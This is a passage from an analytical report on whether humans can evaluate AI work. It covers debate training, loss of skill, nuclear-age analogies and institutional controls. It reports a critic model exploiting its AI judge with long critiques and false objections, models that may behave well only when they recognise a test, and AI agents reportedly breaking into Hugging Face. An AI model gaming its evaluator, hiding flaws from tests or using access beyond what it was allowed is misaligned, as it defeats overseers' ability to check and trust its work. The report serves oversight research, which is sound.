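*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Google DeepMind. RLAIF is training on feedback from an AI judge instead of human ratings. The researchers trained a model on mathematics problems, and a weaker model from the same family judged its solutions. In the ordinary version, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, the model also learned to criticise solutions, and the judge saw a critique too. The researchers knew the correct answers but did not use them in either version.

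In the ordinary version, the judge's ratings rose while the solutions got worse and the judge became less able to tell right from wrong. With debate, the judge remained reliable for much longer. The best accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, while a model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the difference:

(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

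The delay in the decline matters more than the two extra points. Without correct answers to check against, developers can't see when accuracy peaks, so they may train a model well past that point.

The critic could also exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved this but also prevented longer explanations that might have helped. Kenton and colleagues report that Wells and colleagues, using a similar method, saw accuracy rise while the critic learned to fool the judge with false objections. Debate can reduce the incentive to exploit an evaluator's weaknesses, but training a critic to persuade the same evaluator rewards exploiting them too.

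### From experiments to production

Bodkin and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that there is "no documented case" of leading AI companies using such scalable oversight protocols in production. They cite no survey, but the claim is plausible for the debate protocol, since even Google DeepMind's work on it was an experiment on problems with known answers.

The claim is less secure if it covers AI-written critiques. In 2024 OpenAI announced that it was beginning to build AI critics into the work of its human raters, but the announcement is not evidence of regular use. Companies also use AI reviewers for ordinary code, but a reviewer that only approves or rejects a change does not give a person a debate to judge. Companies publish so little about how they train their models that a lack of documents is weak evidence either way.

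### Skills that fade

People who rely on assistance may lose the ability to judge without it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people to supervise the machine and take over when it fails, but deprives them of the practice they need to do so.

Bodkin and colleagues cite more recent evidence. In 2025 Kosmyna and colleagues found that people who used a language model to write essays remembered less of what they had written and felt less ownership of it. In 2026 Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned programmers to learn a new software library with or without AI help. Those with help understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and they were not significantly faster on average.

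These studies concern learning, but a 2025 study of colonoscopies in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues suggests that experts can also lose skills they already have. After doctors began using an AI system that highlights possible growths, they found growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before. The study compared periods before and after the change and didn't assign doctors at random, so something else may have contributed to the drop. No comparable study appears to have followed judges of AI debates over months or years.

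One reply is that a loss of skill may be worth accepting if the assistant improves enough. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, and a skilled evaluator catches half of those mistakes, which leaves 50. Years later, the evaluator catches only one mistake in ten, but a better assistant makes only 50, which leaves 45, slightly fewer than before. Most people accept the same trade-off with calculators. But somebody must still be skilled enough to find out whether the assistant has improved.

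Another reply is that people can keep practising if the assistant acts as a critic instead of giving a verdict, because someone still has to read the line it flags as suspicious. The judges that stopped checking after hearing a critic in Elasky and colleagues' experiments were AI models, but people may be tempted to stop too. Comprehension audits would counter this more directly, because staff who could no longer explain their work would fail them.

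### Whether one remedy serves both gaps

Anders's exercises could help a careless evaluator. Somebody who vividly imagines a power cut in a hospital may read a plan for the power grid more closely. But a closer reading doesn't help someone who lacks the expertise to see the flaw. Fear could also make evaluators too strict, as the AI warnings about manipulation did for some people.

Debate and critiques could help with Anders's gap by making consequences harder to overlook. A critic could point out the deaths that the heatwave plan would cause, but the judge might then know about the deaths and still feel little about them. None of the experiments on assisted evaluation tested whether judges felt more, and nothing in their design suggests that they would.

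A different kind of procedure does address the failure to respond to numbers. A government agency can decide that every death it prevents has the same value, so that saving 200,000 people counts a hundred times as much as saving 2,000, whatever its staff feel. Like an AI critic, this rule is an outside aid that makes up for a human limit. If sound decisions are the goal, the two gaps may therefore have more in common than Anders's remedy suggests.

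Anders would have seen a danger in this solution, because he complained that people use calculation to avoid asking whether a goal is right. An agency with a perfectly consistent rule for counting deaths could still use it to choose targets for a hydrogen bomb. He wanted people to be unable to go through with such a plan, and no one has shown that any method of assisted evaluation has that effect.

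## What each answer implies for lessons from the nuclear age

An obvious reply to warnings that AI is outrunning human understanding is that people made the same complaint about the bomb, and the world survived. Anders published his complaint in 1956, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since. Whether this should calm anyone about AI depends on whether the nuclear gap and the AI gap are the same problem. If they are, people have seventy years of experience with it, but if they aren't, the nuclear record may be irrelevant to AI.

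### What seventy years of survival are worth

Invented numbers can illustrate how much the answer matters. Suppose a gap of this kind is either dangerous, with an 80% chance of catastrophe within 70 years, or survivable, with a 10% chance, and that a reader considers the two equally likely before looking at any history.

The world would get through 70 years with a dangerous gap 20% of the time, and with a survivable one 90% of the time. After 70 years without a catastrophe, the chance that the Promethean gap is dangerous is therefore

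(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 18%

A reader who is only 30% sure that the AI gap is the same problem can't apply the whole of this drop to AI. For that reader, the chance that the AI gap is dangerous is

0.3 × 18% + 0.7 × 50% ≈ 40%

| How sure the reader is that the gaps are the same | Chance that the AI gap is dangerous | Chance of an AI catastrophe in 70 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 45% |
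| 30% | 40% | 38% |
| 70% | 28% | 29% |
| 100% | 18% | 23% |

The calculation is crude because it treats the gaps as either identical or unrelated, although they probably overlap for some outputs. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 papers on existential risk from AI, criticise that literature for its "speculative calculations". Nobody should take the percentages calculated here as estimates. They only show that the argument for calm is weak for anyone who doubts that the gaps are the same.

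Another difficulty is that only survivors can make the calculation. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) describes the resulting bias for asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. People who use the past to estimate how often disasters happen will underestimate the frequency of those that would have left no survivors. If a nuclear war were certain to kill everyone, anybody who looked back would find seventy years of survival, whether the gap was dangerous or not. On the strictest view, survival is then no evidence either way, and the reader should stay at 50%.

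That is probably too strict. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives because every member of a firing squad misses. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he would be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. Many people might also survive a nuclear war, and they could do the calculation with a much worse result. Still, the bias is a reason to find the 18% less reassuring than it looks.

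### Retaliation and the taboo

Anders argued that imagination failed to restrain the bomb's owners. If he was right, something else must have restrained them, and the seventy years are evidence about the gap only with those other restraints in place. So even a reader who is certain that the gaps are the same should ask whether the restraints would work for AI.

Retaliation is the simplest explanation for nuclear restraint. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, the economist Thomas Schelling (2005) said that the prospect of a nuclear reply made it look unwise for either the United States or the Soviet Union to start a nuclear war except in the worst military emergency, and no such emergency arose. To be deterred, a government only has to know that the other side's bombs work and that the other side could tell who had attacked, so it doesn't have to judge the hidden quality of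 anything.

Deterrence therefore works on people who know what they are about to do, and a developer who releases an AI system with an undiscovered flaw doesn't. The threat of a lawsuit may make the developer pay for more checking, which helps if reviewers are short of time, but it won't reveal a flaw that no reviewer can see. If a government planned to use AI as a weapon, the threat of retaliation might restrain it much as it has with nuclear weapons, but the government's problem would be closer to Anders's gap.

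Fear of retaliation also can't explain why nuclear powers didn't use nuclear weapons in wars against countries that had none. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald made this point in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), arguing that a moral prohibition on using the bomb had developed since 1945. Schelling's examples of restraint include the United States in Korea and Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, a war it lost.

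The taboo on using nuclear weapons had powerful opponents. In 1953 John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State, told colleagues that they must somehow remove it. Two years later President Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet". But in 1964 President Johnson said there was "no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon" and spoke of 19 years in which no nation had used one against another. Schelling thought those years had become a reason for restraint, because a president who used the bomb would end a long tradition.

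The taboo applies to all nuclear weapons, whatever their size. By about 1960 engineers could make nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional bombs, but the taboo covered these too. Schelling recalls that in the 1970s, arms control experts unanimously dismissed a plan to generate clean electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs underground. A general who follows such a rule doesn't have to picture the victims of each strike or weigh one strike against another.

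But people may have needed imagination to create the rule. Schelling quotes the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who watched the commemorations forty years after Hiroshima and thought the event was acquiring something like religious force. If he was right, people turned their horror into a lasting rule, much as some donors briefly moved by the photograph of Alan Kurdi set up monthly payments. Anders would then have been wrong that imagination had failed completely, but right that people had to keep exercising it.

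A taboo also requires that people can tell when someone breaks it, and nobody could overlook a nuclear attack on a city. Governments could set similarly clear limits for AI, for example by agreeing that no AI system may order a nuclear launch. They could not do the same for reliance on flawed outputs, because nobody can tell whether someone is relying on a good proof or a bad one.

The nuclear taboo also grew stronger with every year in which nobody used the bomb, whereas people use AI outputs every day and are getting used to it. In an essay on Anders for Compact, Robert Bellafiore writes that what frightened Anders most about new technology was that people get used to it. Optimists offer this as reassurance, but Anders feared that people would accept even the atom bomb as one more ordinary device.

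### Treaties and the capacity to do without

Treaties restrict things that inspectors can find. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons had some success because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to do without. Those efforts still took decades of diplomacy, a treaty, an international agency and even military force. Narayanan and Kapoor see no similar physical bottleneck for AI, since its basic techniques are widely known, and they expect rival states to match the most advanced systems within months.

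Governments can still count computer chips, and a limit on chips restricts how much work AI systems can do. Inspectors could enforce that limit perfectly without learning whether a particular design or proof is sound. The limit might slow AI output enough for reviewers to catch up, so it would help more if reviewers lack time than if they lack the ability to judge the work.

Schelling thought one of the most important nuclear restraints was both sides' spending on the ability to fight without nuclear weapons, rather than a treaty. In the 1960s NATO built up its conventional forces so that it could fight a non-nuclear war in Europe. Soviet officials denied that such a war was possible, but their government also spent heavily on aircraft that could carry conventional bombs. The nearest equivalent for AI would be for an organisation to pay some of its staff to keep doing the work themselves,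 so that it can refuse an output nobody is able to judge. This is expensive, and a competitor may decline to do the same.

### Luck

Schelling called the absence of nuclear war a stunning achievement or, if not that, "stunning good fortune". The recorded near misses suggest that luck played a part. In November 1979, screens at the North American air defence command showed a massive Soviet attack because somebody had fed a training scenario into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars and found no sign of an attack.

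In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. He had no time to find the fault, so he judged the machine's output by what he knew about war, and another officer might have reached a different conclusion.

Near misses make survival less reassuring. To continue with invented numbers, suppose that a world that survives a dangerous gap has several near misses 90% of the time, and one that survives a harmless gap has them 30% of the time. The chance that the gap is dangerous then rises from 18% to

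(0.10 × 0.9) ÷ (0.10 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.3) = 40%

The reader who is 30% sure that the gaps are the same now ends up at 47%, barely below the original 50%.

People also learn within minutes that a missile alarm was false, because no missiles arrive. A hidden flaw in an AI system's work can go years without causing harm or leaving a trace, so people may have many near misses without learning from them. People do notice visible harm. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Platformer's *Congress proposes an AI kill switch* reports that lawmakers took an interest as details emerged. But Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the dates in OpenAI's technical report.

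### Managing AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that ordinary institutions can manage AI without anyone fully understanding it. Their argument doesn't depend on humanity having survived nuclear weapons. They leave military AI out of their analysis and consider nuclear weapons the wrong analogy for other AI. For accidents, they prefer to compare AI with nuclear power, which had no arms race because a country that neglects safety mostly harms itself. They also believe AI risk has no useful reference class, so they would presumably reject the invented calculation.

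They agree that having a person approve every decision an AI system makes rarely works. Either people start approving decisions without checking them, or a competitor with fewer safeguards wins. They would rely more on methods that engineers and security experts already use. This report adds the last column of the table, which shows whether each method still works when people can't evaluate the output.

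| Method | How it works | Does somebody have to judge the output? |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The system gets only the access that its task requires | No |
| Circuit breaker | Operations stop automatically past a safety threshold | No, once somebody has chosen the threshold |
| Reversible actions | People can undo what the system has done | Only well enough to notice trouble |
| Monitoring | People step in when the system behaves unexpectedly | Partly, since they must know what to expect |
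| Auditing | Auditors assess how well the system meets its goals | Yes |

Like deterrence, the first two methods have the great advantage of not requiring anyone to find a hidden flaw. An agent with no access to a bank's live payment system can't steal from it, however well it hides its intentions. But limiting access does little about an output that people act on themselves, such as a water plan or a finding in AI safety research. Such an output has influence because people believe it, and a circuit breaker doesn't trip when they believe something false.

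For such cases, Narayanan and Kapoor point to how organisations adopt technology. A system has to prove itself on unimportant work before anyone trusts it with important decisions. If a robot is told to fetch paperclips quickly and tries to steal them, its owners will shut it down and redesign it. This is a good argument about failures that people can see, but it is weaker when a flaw is invisible even in the early tasks, or when a model behaves well because it recognises a test. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an important but solvable engineering problem, and add that AI also helps to detect it and that developers can examine a model's internals.

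Their critics doubt that AI will spread through institutions so slowly. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, not the most careful. Hospitals were slow to adopt AI tools for predicting sepsis, but the reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any institution deciding that they should. A hospital can't audit or restrict a tool if it doesn't know that its doctors are using it.

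The deeper disagreement is about how capable AI will become. Narayanan and Kapoor say control is much more tractable if AI systems won't be meaningfully more capable than people working with AI's help. The AI Futures Project expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to leave such people far behind. In mathematics, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof already challenges the first view, since the company's staff contributed so little to the argument. But a proof checker lets people control work they could not have done, and Narayanan and Kapoor count formal verification among their methods. The critics' case is therefore strongest for work that no program can check.

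The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) takes a position between the two in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. As Kapoor and Narayanan summarise it, he accepts that AI's economic effects are arriving slowly but thinks its risks are abnormal, because dangerous abilities emerge that even its developers did not foresee. He believes this justifies extraordinary measures, including limits on what companies may sell.

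In their May 2026 answer to him, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They argue that programs that find software vulnerabilities have been "superhuman" for years, and that defenders coped by using the same programs to repair their own systems. They concede that teenagers could for a time bring down major websites on the early internet, that the transition to AI won't be smooth by default, and that the US government has done too little to prepare.

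Resilience suits harms that people notice and survive. A city can restore power after a cyberattack, but it can't recover from a nuclear war in the same way, and it can't repair a flaw it doesn't know about. Institutions also need something to inspect. When Google claimed that a team of its agents had built an operating system for about $900, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues objected in their newsletter that nobody outside the company could tell whether the agents had copied existing code, because Google had not released the prompt, the code or the logs.
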